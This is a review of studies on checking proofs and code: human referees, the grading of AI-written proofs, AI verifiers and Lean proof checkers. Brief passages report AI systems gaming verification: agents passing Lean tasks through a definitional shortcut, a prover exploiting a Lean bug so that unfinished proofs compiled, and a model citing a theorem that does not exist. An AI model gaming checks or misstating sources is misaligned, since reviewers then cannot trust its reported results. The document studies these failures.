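Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs and interviewed them about how they did it. When a step was given without a reason, they sometimes constructed a rigorous proof of it and sometimes settled for an informal argument. They also tested some claims on examples, which is quick but depends on choosing the right ones. Testing line 4 of one proof with p = 5, 6 and 7 would not reveal the error, because the claim is true for all three values, but testing it with 8 or 9 would.

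Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged short proofs. The mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often than the students did, probably to work out why one followed from the other. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The recordings showed little evidence that mathematicians skim a proof for its structure before reading it closely, as some say they do. Weber and Mejía-Ramos replied that such data could not rule out skimming, and a proof of a few lines has little structure to skim for.

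Moving between neighbouring lines is a good way to check line 3 of the invented proof against line 2. It would not help much in checking line 4 against line 1 if the two were 17 pages apart.

The mathematicians in the eye-movement study sometimes disagreed on whether a proof was valid, even though the proofs were short. To follow this up, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) gave 109 research mathematicians one short argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x, in a study reported in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*. The argument starts from the standard formula for the integral of xᵏ, which works for every k except −1, and takes the limit as k approaches −1. This gives the right answer, but the argument does not justify treating the limit of the integrals as the integral of the limit.

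About 27% of the mathematicians judged the argument valid and 73% invalid. At those rates, two mathematicians picked at random from the group would disagree 39% of the time.

### Memory limits or different standards

Working memory overload probably does not explain this disagreement. The argument takes up less than a page, and the readers were professionals judging undergraduate calculus. Applied mathematicians were also more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and there is no reason to think they have less working memory.

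The experimenters got better evidence by telling the mathematicians who had accepted the argument about an objection that others had raised. Anyone who had overlooked the problem should then have changed their verdict, but most did not. They had apparently seen the gap and thought that an author could leave it to the reader. A minority changed their minds and may have missed the gap at first.

The 2013 experiment therefore mostly measured mathematicians' standards for judging a proof. It used only one argument, chosen because opinions about it might differ. Mathematicians would probably agree much more about a clear error, such as line 4 of the invented proof, once someone pointed it out. Still, the result makes it harder to measure how accurately people review proofs, because experts may understand a proof equally well but disagree on the correct verdict.

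None of these studies shows how reliably mathematicians find errors as proofs get longer. Using short proofs was sensible, because a mathematician can judge one in a single sitting, but it leaves out long proofs, where a dropped hypothesis is hardest to notice.

### The refereeing of the Kepler conjecture

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs, data and results. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave it to a panel of 12 referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth.

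The referees worked on Hales's proof for about four years and held a seminar to go through it. In 2003 they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, wrote to Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem" and would not be able to certify the proof in future. The journal published the mathematical part in 2005.

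According to MacPherson, the referees based the 99% on checks of many individual statements, all of which they found correct, including some that took weeks to confirm. This is good evidence that Hales was careful, but weaker evidence that the whole proof was right. As an invented example, if one step in a 1,000-step proof is wrong, referees who check 200 steps at random have an 80% chance of never looking at it. Even if they do look at it, they might still approve it if the error is a dropped hypothesis.

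The referees ran out of effort before they had checked the whole proof, but their accuracy did not collapse. They reported no error that later turned out to be imaginary, and they did not claim to have verified more than they had. Their difficulty was closer to having too much material to cover than to being unable to consider more than four related variables at once. Hales and colleagues eventually settled the question with a formal proof that a computer could check.

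Few organisations could afford to have 12 experts review something for four years. Most reviewers also have to give a verdict, so a code reviewer who samples a change and reports being 99% certain that it is correct has in practice approved it.

### Grading AI-written proofs

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not yet published. The first batch, in February 2026, had ten problems and no formal grading. Moskowitz, in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, reports that the organisers found some of the solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". For example, OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it initially thought its proof for the second problem was probably right, but decided it was wrong after reading the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

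For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the grading. Two or three referees read each solution. Solutions could be up to 12 pages long and were labelled with an animal's name instead of the AI system's. The referees chose between four grades, giving the most weight to correctness. A solution with an error counted as needing only minor revisions if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction.

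The editors then combined the recommendations into one decision for each of the 39 solutions.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen solutions passed, counting those that needed minor revisions, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil has only nine grades because a technical fault stopped it from answering one problem. Many of the solutions that needed minor revisions were mathematically correct but did not cite work they relied on.

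The referees seem to have agreed far more than the mathematicians in the 2013 experiment. The editors' summaries describe unanimous recommendations on at least 22 solutions and a clear split on only two. One split was between flawless and minor revisions, so both referees accepted the mathematics. The other was between major revisions and rejection. The AI system had wrongly claimed that a key fact was in the literature, and the referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

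The agreement probably had several causes. Many of the rejected solutions were obviously bad, and some were openly presented as incomplete. The referees also had a written rule for borderline cases, whereas the mathematicians in 2013 had to apply their own standards. Finally, the referees worked in the same building and could ask one another mathematical questions, though only for clarification, so their judgements were not fully independent.

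Agreement also doesn't show that the referees found every error, because nobody knows how many there were.

### Where the errors were

The referees repeatedly noticed that AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. A reader who gives every line of such a proof equal attention would spend most of their effort where errors are least likely. Readers also lose a useful signal of difficulty, because human authors usually write more about the steps they found hard.

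Citations were another weak point. On a geometry problem written by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to one of his earlier papers and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem. All three referees caught this, as one would expect of specialists who know the literature, but someone who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the theorem would have found no error.

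The same system made a subtler error, resembling line 4 of the invented proof, in a problem about random processes. It used a known result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning that it can fail on a negligible set of cases. The proof needed the stronger version. All three referees rejected the solution, but the editors remark that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. Finding it depends on knowing a particular fact, as with the loop that Dunsmore's students all missed.

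### What the grading cost

Thirty referees working for two days is 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced all ten of its solutions for $117. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. It quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, who called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task". Another organiser, Mohammed Abouzaid, told Moskowitz that one of the main findings was how hard the solutions were to check.

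Even correct proofs could be slow to read. One referee judged a solution essentially flawless but found its technical arguments so interleaved and unmotivated that the solution was difficult to check line by line. Better writing could have reduced the load on the reader without changing the mathematics.

AI systems did better on a third batch in October 2026. In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), referees again didn't know which system had written each answer, and they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its answers received negative average scores for exposition (First Proof, 2026).

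Negative scores for correctness were also new, and they gave systems a reason to withhold answers that were likely to be wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. Anthropic's entry withheld five answers and got three of the other five right. Withholding answers that are likely to be wrong saves referees a lot of work, since rejecting a plausible wrong proof can take as long as approving a good one.

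If most AI proofs become correct but remain hard to read, referees may sensibly check each one less, as in Lijo's model.

### Errors in OpenAI's papers

Two reviews of OpenAI's mathematics in 2026 seem to give opposite estimates. One found no confirmed serious error in any main result, and the other found mistakes in every paper it covered.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) covers ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August, together with formal versions that a proof checker had accepted. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 reports and notes on the ten chapters of OpenAI's manuscript, and concluded that no confirmed substantive error in a principal result had survived scrutiny. They acknowledge that they helped to organise and write the reviews they assess, so they are not outside judges.

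Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim that the reviews prove the ten chapters correct. Three chapters had only one report each. Some reviewers recalculated constants and checked lemmas, while others concentrated on the structure of the argument or the exposition. Two reviewers of the eighth chapter confirmed no errors, but one asked for minor revisions and the other for major ones, because the analysis was too compressed to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki classify this as incomplete verification instead of averaging the two recommendations.

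The audit also includes a false alarm. A reviewer of the sixth chapter found what looked like a serious mistake in a probability formula. In the typeset manuscript, a bar over one symbol showed that the formula referred to failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer read a formula about success. The objection was correct for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it after looking at the original. Counting reported errors without checking them would have included a mistake that wasn't in the proof.

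The second review used OSVerify, an AI verifier that Nie, Ye and colleagues built and described in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). OSVerify divides a proof into smaller and smaller pieces, proposes possible errors in each, and checks every proposed error separately. They ran it on 11 OpenAI preprints that claimed to solve central problems in various fields. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, which OpenAI's internal models had overlooked, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions remained valid after revision.

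The 11 preprints were different papers from the ten August results that the human auditors checked. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026), a mathematician who helped develop OSVerify, traces the preprints to a much larger release in October. The topics Liu lists, including Kakeya sets in four dimensions and distances between points in the plane, do not match any of the August results. The mistakes in the preprints are therefore not evidence that the auditors missed anything, and the audit gives no assurance about the October papers.

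The October release contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the claimed results came with a complete formal proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised 14, together 2.4% of the total. All 11 manuscripts that were checked had mistakes, which suggests that early readers had found only a small share of the mistakes in the release. But the 11 were not a random sample, so they don't show that all 722 contain errors, and some of their mistakes may have been too small to prompt a revision until someone pointed them out.

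### A flawed argument and a false theorem

The two reviews could both have been right, even about the same papers, because they counted different kinds of error. The auditors looked for substantive errors in principal results, while OSVerify reported mistakes that authors could correct while keeping their main conclusions.

The invented proof fails in both ways. The theorem does not hold for every whole number greater than 1, so no argument could prove it. It is true if perfect squares are excluded, but the argument still fails. An author could repair the argument by choosing a prime that appears an odd number of times in the factorisation of p, such as the 3 in 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, and applying line 1 to that prime.

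A mathematician who only wants to use the final theorem may not care that its proof had to be repaired, but someone who borrows a lemma from the middle of the proof does, because the lemma may be false even if the theorem is true. For example, "if p divides a², then p divides a" holds for every prime p but not for every integer p, so it would cause trouble in any later paper that copied it without the word "prime".

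Other work can also support a theorem without showing that anyone checked the original proof properly. One of OpenAI's August results disproved a conjecture by Alain Connes, and a separate paper by Zhou, who also used an AI system, gave another counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the conjecture would probably stay disproved even if OpenAI's argument had a flaw, but that Zhou did not reproduce OpenAI's stronger result, which gives infinitely many examples. The truth of a theorem is therefore weak evidence that its referees checked the proof well, since they may have missed an error that did not affect whether the theorem was true.

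### Finding an error and confirming it

Experts could confirm the mistakes in the 11 preprints once OSVerify had pointed them out, but Nie and colleagues think people might have needed substantial effort to find them unaided. Code reviewers similarly find swapped arguments hard to notice but easy to recognise. Nie and colleagues compared finding errors with checking proposed ones by testing an AI model on research-level proofs. When the model judged whole proofs, it ranked a randomly chosen flawed proof as more suspect than a valid one 68% of the time. When it judged specific proposed errors, it ranked serious ones above the rest 90% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on either task. Nobody has run the same comparison on mathematicians.

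Reviewers can miss an error even after many readings. OSVerify found an error that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. If each AI round had had an independent 20% chance of finding the error, the 12 rounds together would have had a 93% chance. The rounds probably shared a blind spot, like the AI reviewers that Litvak pooled.

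OSVerify also misses errors. Nie and colleagues tested it on 94 graded solutions to First Proof problems, 59 of them invalid, with a cut-off set so that it rejected no more than 5% of the valid ones. It rejected 58% of the invalid ones and missed about 25, while the same model voting on whole proofs rejected 36%. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model for this test and a stronger one for the OpenAI papers. But they chose the cut-off using the same 94 solutions, so the 58% is somewhat optimistic.

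## Whether splitting, ordering and checklists help reviewers

OSVerify splits a proof into pieces before checking it for errors. Software teams and mathematicians have devised similar aids for human reviewers. In the column change, a tool that removed unrelated edits would leave the reviewer with less to read. A better order would put the `columnMoved` method next to the call. A checklist could include the order of the arguments, so the reviewer wouldn't have to think of checking it. A structured proof lists the earlier facts that each step relies on, so the reader knows where to look back. In experiments, these aids have helped less than one might expect.

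### Splitting a change in two

Developers often put unrelated edits into the same change. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase et al., 2019) tested whether separating such edits helps reviewers. In the study, 28 developers and students reviewed a change to JPacman, a small Java imitation of an arcade game. The change gave one enemy new behaviour and moved a method shared by all the enemies into one place. It covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects. Half of the participants reviewed it as one pull request and half as two.

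| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Median review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

The detection rates, 48% and 40%, did not differ significantly. But with only 14 people in each group, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of half a defect per person.

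The number of false alarms did differ significantly (p = 0.03), though the experimenters did not correct for testing several outcomes. One experimenter also had to judge which remarks were false alarms and which were suggestions. Counting both, people with one pull request made 13 remarks that did not identify a planted defect, and people with two made 20. Splitting therefore didn't lead reviewers to comment less, but it may have made their comments better informed. In the screen recordings, people with two pull requests more often opened related files before judging a piece of code. One person with one pull request raised a false alarm by objecting that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too.

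The experiment was a weak test of whether splitting relieves overload, because the change took only about a quarter of an hour to review and was less than half as long as the search change in Baum's experiment. Participants in both groups said they had no difficulty understanding it, which suggests there was no overload to relieve. Only one of the 28 participants found the third defect, so splitting didn't remove whatever made it hard to find.

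Di Biase and colleagues wanted to check an earlier, more favourable result. In that experiment, 18 computer science students answered questions about 12 changes, half divided by topic and half shown file by file. Their scores were 18% higher on average for the divided changes (p = 0.01), and they took about as long on both kinds. Each student worked in both ways, so differences in ability mattered less and the experiment was more sensitive.

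However, most of the questions were about what a change did rather than about defects. One was whether a change addressed any issues besides the main one, and a student who saw that change divided into three pieces had a strong hint. The changes were also short, averaging 38 changed lines, and the experimenters used only those that their tool had divided the same way human judges did. Together, the two experiments suggest that splitting helps people understand the purpose of a change, but not that it helps them find defects.

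### Where to cut

Barnett, Bird and colleagues built ClusterChanges at Microsoft to divide code changes automatically (*Helping developers help themselves*, 2015). The tool groups two edits if they are in the same method, or if one changes a definition and the other changes a place that uses it. It also groups edits to two uses of the same definition if that definition is elsewhere in the changed files. If one edit belongs with a second and the second with a third, all three go into one group. The column change would stay in one group, because it adds both the `columnMoved` method and the call to it.

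When Barnett and colleagues ran the tool on 1,000 changes to Microsoft Office, nearly 42% contained more than one substantial group. They asked 20 developers how well the tool had divided their own changes, and 16 agreed with the result. So unrelated edits often end up in the same change, and a program can usually separate them sensibly. But the developers already understood their changes, so their agreement doesn't show that splitting a change would help a reviewer find more defects.

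A later tool, ChgCutter, also builds a version of the program that contains only one group of edits, so that group can be tested separately. According to *Decomposing Composite Changes for Code Review and Regression Test* (2019), the tool divided 28 changes with 95.7% accuracy, and engineers at PayPal found it helpful for understanding and validating changes.

Splitting can also hide a defect. Suppose one edit makes a program save dates to a file with the day first, and another makes it read them back with the month first. Neither edit uses anything that the other defines, so ClusterChanges would probably put them in separate groups. A reviewer could approve both, and the program would read 5 March as 3 May. Someone who saw the two edits together would have a chance to notice the mismatch, but two people who each reviewed only one group would not.

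The same rules help with ordering because they keep a method near its callers. Baum's comparison of good and bad orders was inconclusive, so it remains uncertain whether this helps reviewers find defects.

### Checklists and guided reviews

Some of the same researchers later used the three jEdit changes from Baum's experiment to test checklists. They recruited Java developers from an outsourcing company in India and analysed results from 67 of them. One group had no aid. A second had a checklist of 18 questions beside the code. Each planted defect had at least one relevant question, but no question revealed where a defect was. The third group had a guided checklist, which went through the classes and methods one at a time, highlighted the relevant code and showed only the questions that applied to it. Reviewers in this group had to tick off each question before they could continue.

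| Change | Detection rate with no aid | With checklist | With guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| File | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Search | 1% | 4% | 2% |

These rates are far below those of Baum's reviewers (59% for the column change and 35% for each of the others). Most of the developers in the checklist experiment rarely reviewed code, and on average they got fewer than half of the questions about the two larger changes right. A checklist is of little use to reviewers who can't follow the code well enough to answer its questions. The difference between the two sets of reviewers was far larger than any difference between the aids.

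The guided checklist seemed to help with the column change, where 15 people using it found nine defects and 27 people without an aid found six. But those 15 also spent longer on the review (25 minutes compared with 14). Once the researchers allowed for review time, stress and other factors, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

The ordinary checklist did best on the search change, but this result depends on even fewer defects. Twenty people with the checklist found eight, and 25 without an aid found three. The guided checklist gave no clear benefit on either of the larger changes, although people using it spent about half an hour longer on the whole experiment. The researchers suspect that it gave them too little freedom in how to read. It also kept directing them to a single class or method, which may be the wrong place to look for a defect that involves two.

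After each change, participants rated their cognitive load on a seven-point scale. For the search change, the average was 5.3 without an aid, 4.7 with the checklist and 5.0 with the guided checklist. Only the ordinary checklist lowered the load significantly. More experienced reviewers also tended to report a lower load.

But a lower load did not reliably go with better reviews. In the column change, people who reported a higher load found more defects. The questionnaire asked about effort as well as difficulty, so a reviewer who gave up early could report a low load. So an aid that makes reviewing feel easier may not make it more accurate.

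The 67 developers found only 78 defects in total, too few to tell whether checklists help more with delocalized defects than with others. The experiment also had too few practised reviewers to show whether a checklist would help people who already ask themselves such questions.

### Proofs that list what each step relies on

Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, describes a way of writing proofs that makes it "harder to prove things that are not true". Each step has a number that later steps can cite. The earlier proof about √p can be written in this style for the case where the theorem is true. Let p be a prime, and suppose √p = a/b, a fraction in lowest terms. The proof uses the lemma that if p is prime and p divides a², then p divides a.

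1. a² = pb². *From the assumption that √p = a/b.*
2. p divides a. *From step 1 and the lemma, because p is prime.*
3. p divides b. *From steps 1 and 2 and the lemma, because p is prime.*
4. This is a contradiction, so √p is not a fraction. *From steps 2 and 3, because a/b is in lowest terms.*

The last step combines the others to complete the proof. In *Hierarchical proofs*, which explains the notation for proofs of this kind, it is called the QED step. Any step can also have a proof of its own at a lower level. Step 3 skips some algebra, which the author could supply as follows:

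- 3.1. a = pc for some whole number c. *From step 2.*
- 3.2. b² = pc². *From steps 1 and 3.1.*
- 3.3. p divides b. *From step 3.2 and the lemma, because p is prime.*

A reader who is already convinced of step 3 can skip these lines.

In the flawed version, p was any whole number greater than 1, so an author who wrote "because p is prime" to justify step 2 would have had no support for that claim. A careless author could still cite the lemma and forget its condition, but the reader would then know which lemma to look up, even if it was 17 pages back.

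Lamport writes that he developed the format, described in his earlier paper *How to Write a Proof*, because his conventional proofs had "collapsed under the weight of the complexity" and he could not keep track of what he had proved. The evidence for the format is mainly his experience of using it for twenty years. Few others have adopted it. After giving a talk to mathematicians about the later paper, Lamport found them open to the idea but still not ready to try it.

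### Experiments on how people read structured proofs

The best experimental evidence concerns a different format, proposed by the mathematics educator Uri Leron, which starts with a summary of the main ideas and fills in the details at lower levels. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) had 300 advanced mathematics students at American universities read one of two proofs, in this format or as ordinary text. The students then answered multiple-choice questions without looking back at the proof.

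For one proof, which used familiar methods from calculus, 76% of those who read the structured version could identify a good summary, compared with 63% of those who read the ordinary version. The two groups did about equally well on questions about why particular steps were justified (84% and 85%).

The other proof used less familiar ideas to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Of the students with the structured version, 63% could apply this proof to an example, compared with 91% of the others. They also did worse on the question about justification (40% compared with 54%), though that difference could easily be due to chance. The summary seems to have helped students see the plan of a proof, but not understand its individual steps.

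Fuller and colleagues also interviewed 18 students, and 14 of them complained that the structured proofs jumped around too much. One said they had forgotten the claim by the time they reached the support for it. Putting the main ideas at the top separates them from their proofs, so a format meant to reduce complexity can also add to the demands on working memory.

Readers apparently still benefit from knowing a proof's conclusion in advance, as long as they don't have to remember too many claims before reaching the proofs. In *Organization and Comprehensibility in Scientific Proofs*, Dee-Lucas and Larkin (1990) tested 70 undergraduates in three experiments on texts that presented a scientific principle and its proof. The texts were harder to understand when the proof came before the principle.

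Another format, the e-proof, is closer to Lamport's because it highlights the logical connections between parts of an on-screen proof. In a study that Fuller and colleagues describe, students who used an e-proof did no better on later tests than students who read the same proof as ordinary text, and did worse than students who saw it in a lecture.

None of these results directly tests Lamport's claim, which is about avoiding errors. The students read correct proofs, and the tests measured their understanding, not whether they could spot a false step. A list of dependencies is most useful to someone who still has the proof in front of them and stops to check each dependency.

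In *Augmented Proof*, Harriman, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested whether secondary school students could find and correct mistakes in geometry proofs. Students read the proofs either in the usual two columns or in an interface that also organised the information around patterns in the diagram. Those who used the new interface did significantly better. Since two-column proofs already give a reason next to each statement, the improvement must have come from the extra organisation. The result is encouraging for the idea of bringing related information together, though school geometry is much simpler than research mathematics.

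### Checking the parts of a proof separately

AI verifiers can also struggle with long proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a format, similar to Lamport's, meant to help them. An AI model rewrites a proof as a set of modules in ordinary mathematical language. Each module contains its premises, its conclusion, the proof connecting them and a list of the other modules it uses. These dependencies must not be circular.

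The verifier then checks one module at a time. It assumes that any other module used in the proof is correct, but checks that the proof establishes that module's premises before relying on its conclusion. In the flawed proof about √p, the lemma would be a module with the premise that p is prime. The module that uses the lemma would have to show that p is prime, which it could not do.

Barkallah and colleagues give an example from a solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. An early part of the solution showed that a certain set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later part treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the first statement but not the second. The verifier caught the mistake once the rewritten proof had put the original statement next to the step that relied on it.

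Like grouping code into modules, this method reduces the number of comparisons. If each of 20 parts uses at most three others, reviewers have at most 60 connections to check instead of 190 pairs. As with modules, they can safely skip the other pairs only if the list of connections is complete.

The researchers tested the method on 16 solutions from First Proof's second batch, chosen because the referees had agreed about them. The referees had found 24 distinct errors. In the table, precision is the share of the verifier's reported errors that matched one of these 24.

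| Method, one run with GPT-5.5 | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original proof, judged as a whole | 54% | 76% |
| Rewritten proof, judged module by module | 66% | 77% |

The new method found about 16 errors instead of 13, with almost the same precision. Repeated runs raised its detection rate to 71% but hardly changed the rate for the original proofs. A difference of three errors is small, and the selection left out solutions the referees disagreed on, where a verifier may be most useful.

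The results were worse on research papers, though the model used was also weaker than the one used on the First Proof solutions. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers with 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. Both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors after eight runs. They also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may have been real mistakes that the authors had not mentioned.

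The most useful comparison for human review comes from a test on 200 competition proofs, in which the researchers removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Judging the original proof step by step worked less well than the full method, whether the verifier saw each step in isolation or with the whole proof available. But the verifier still did better with the rewritten proof than with the original when it read the rewritten proof all at once, so the improvement came not only from splitting the proof but also from stating its premises and connections.

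When the AI model rewrites a proof, it may quietly fill a gap or add a mistake. The researchers used an AI model to compare the two versions and correct any differences, but that model can make mistakes too. A set of correct modules can also prove the wrong theorem, so in the First Proof test the verifier separately checked whether the final conclusion answered the original problem. Barkallah and colleagues tested only AI verifiers. Human referees may not benefit as much, since the students complained about jumping around.

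Still, the same approach could make some code easier to review. In the version of the column change with the extra setting, a comment above `columnMoved` could state that the method takes the old position first unless the setting is on. A reviewer could then check the method and each call against the comment without reading all three files together. Without the comment, splitting the change by file would hide the problem. Someone has to check the method as well as the calls, because calls that match an outdated comment could still be wrong.

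## What people still have to check when a computer verifies a proof

The modules in Barkallah and colleagues' format use ordinary mathematical language, so an AI model has to judge whether each one is right. An author can instead write the whole proof in a formal language, with rules so precise that an ordinary program, called a proof checker, can test every step. The best-known proof checker is Lean, which mathematicians use with Mathlib, a shared library of formal definitions and theorems.

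### How a proof checker works

The proof about √p relied on a lemma: if p is prime and p divides a², then p divides a. In Lean, its statement looks like this:

```
theorem prime_lemma (p a : ℕ) (hp : Nat.Prime p) (h : p ∣ a^2) : p ∣ a
```

The brackets list what anyone using the lemma has to supply: two whole numbers p and a, a proof `hp` that p is prime, and a proof `h` that p divides a². The conclusion comes after the last colon. Lean treats the lemma as a function that takes these inputs and returns a proof that p divides a. A proof is therefore data that other proofs can take as input.

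The flawed version would have no proof that p is prime, which `hp` requires, so Lean would report an error at that step.

Authors rarely write out this data by hand. They give short commands, and Lean works out the details. The code that does this may contain bugs, but a small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the trusted component that must check every proof before anyone considers it valid.

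A correct kernel catches every invalid step, however long the proof is. In the earlier formula for finding all k defects, d is therefore 1, and dᵏ is 1 for any k. A longer proof only takes more computing time to check.

Mathematicians settled the Kepler conjecture by having a computer verify the proof, which a journal's referees had given up on certifying. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that Hales and 21 colleagues completed the formal proof in 2014, after more than a decade of work. Someone who wants to rely on it still has to read the statement, that no packing of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, and the definitions behind it, but not the proof itself.

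In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. Kontorovich would not rely on it, because finding the wrong paper would mean checking all 100, but would gladly use a system that wrote ten papers a year with formal proofs, provided that the user could read formal statements well enough to know that they express the intended claims.

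### A theorem about numbers that don't exist

Suppose someone writes their own definition of a prime number. They mean to say that its only divisors are 1 and itself, but forget the second half:

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  1 < p ∧ ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ p → d = 1

theorem sqrt_not_fraction (p a b : ℕ) (hp : IsPrime p) (hb : b ≠ 0) :
    a^2 ≠ p * b^2
```

The definition requires p to be greater than 1 and every divisor of p to equal 1. The theorem is that a² never equals p times b² for such a p, which means that √p is not a fraction.

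Lean accepts the definition and the statement, and the theorem is very easy to prove. The definition requires p to be greater than 1, but it also implies that p equals 1, because every number divides itself. No number can meet both conditions, and from this contradiction one can prove anything, including that √p is not a fraction and that it always is. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. It is true only because no such p exists, just as it is true that everyone in an empty room is over two metres tall.

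If a definition of "prime" wrongly excluded 2, someone who read only a theorem about primes would find nothing wrong with it. To find the error, they would have to read the definition, which may be in another file, or test it on an example. An attempt to prove that 2 is prime would fail at once.

A proof checker protects people from statements that are accidentally false but not from ones that are accidentally too easy, so the false ones do less harm. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, but allows a, b and c to be 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and anyone who tries to prove it will get stuck.

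This matters when AI systems get credit for proofs that pass the checker. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of AI agents that got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted by using a shortcut in a definition instead of giving a real proof.

### Unproved assumptions and bugs in the checker

An author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in place of the missing part, and Lean will assume the result. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that the editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem even if an earlier result it relies on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including `sorryAx` if part of the proof is unfinished. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, and any others in the list need an explanation.

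Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, checked the axioms of every compiled proof. One AI model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, attempted 659 competition problems with up to 128 tries each. Nineteen of its proofs compiled and passed a search for the word "sorry", but the axiom check rejected them because they depended on `sorryAx`. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that 44 proofs compiled in total, so 43% of them were not valid proofs.

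These 19 failures came from a bug in an older version of Lean, not from misstated theorems. The bug let one command fail without the usual warning. Researchers had already reported that the model exploited it, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The 43% is therefore not a general error rate, but it shows how misleading successful compilation can be, since a one-line check would have caught the problem.

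That bug was outside the kernel, but the kernel can have bugs too. Breitner writes that people found very few serious ones for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, but Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake. Breitner therefore created con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a proof of a false statement. That formal proof relies on set theory, which people still have to trust.

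Proofs that include a huge calculation may require more trust. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026), which used about 478,000 processor-hours, explains that Lean accepted the results of compiled programs without the kernel repeating the calculations, so the proof also depends on the compilers. In a toy example, the researchers got Lean to accept a proof of a false statement by using a program compiled from an outdated definition. They guarded against this by recording digital fingerprints of the files they used. Part of the formal Kepler proof also relied on running a compiled program, whose method had already been proved sound.

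### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean, found with the company's AI model Claude. At the 150 lines per hour that Dunsmore's students managed, one person would need 57 years of full-time work to read it.

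A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. People could do this so quickly because the part they had to understand was short. Mathlib's formal statement says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The negative even numbers are called trivial zeros because they are easy to find, and the hypothesis is only about the other zeros. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no ordinary value there, but a function in Lean has to return a value for every input.

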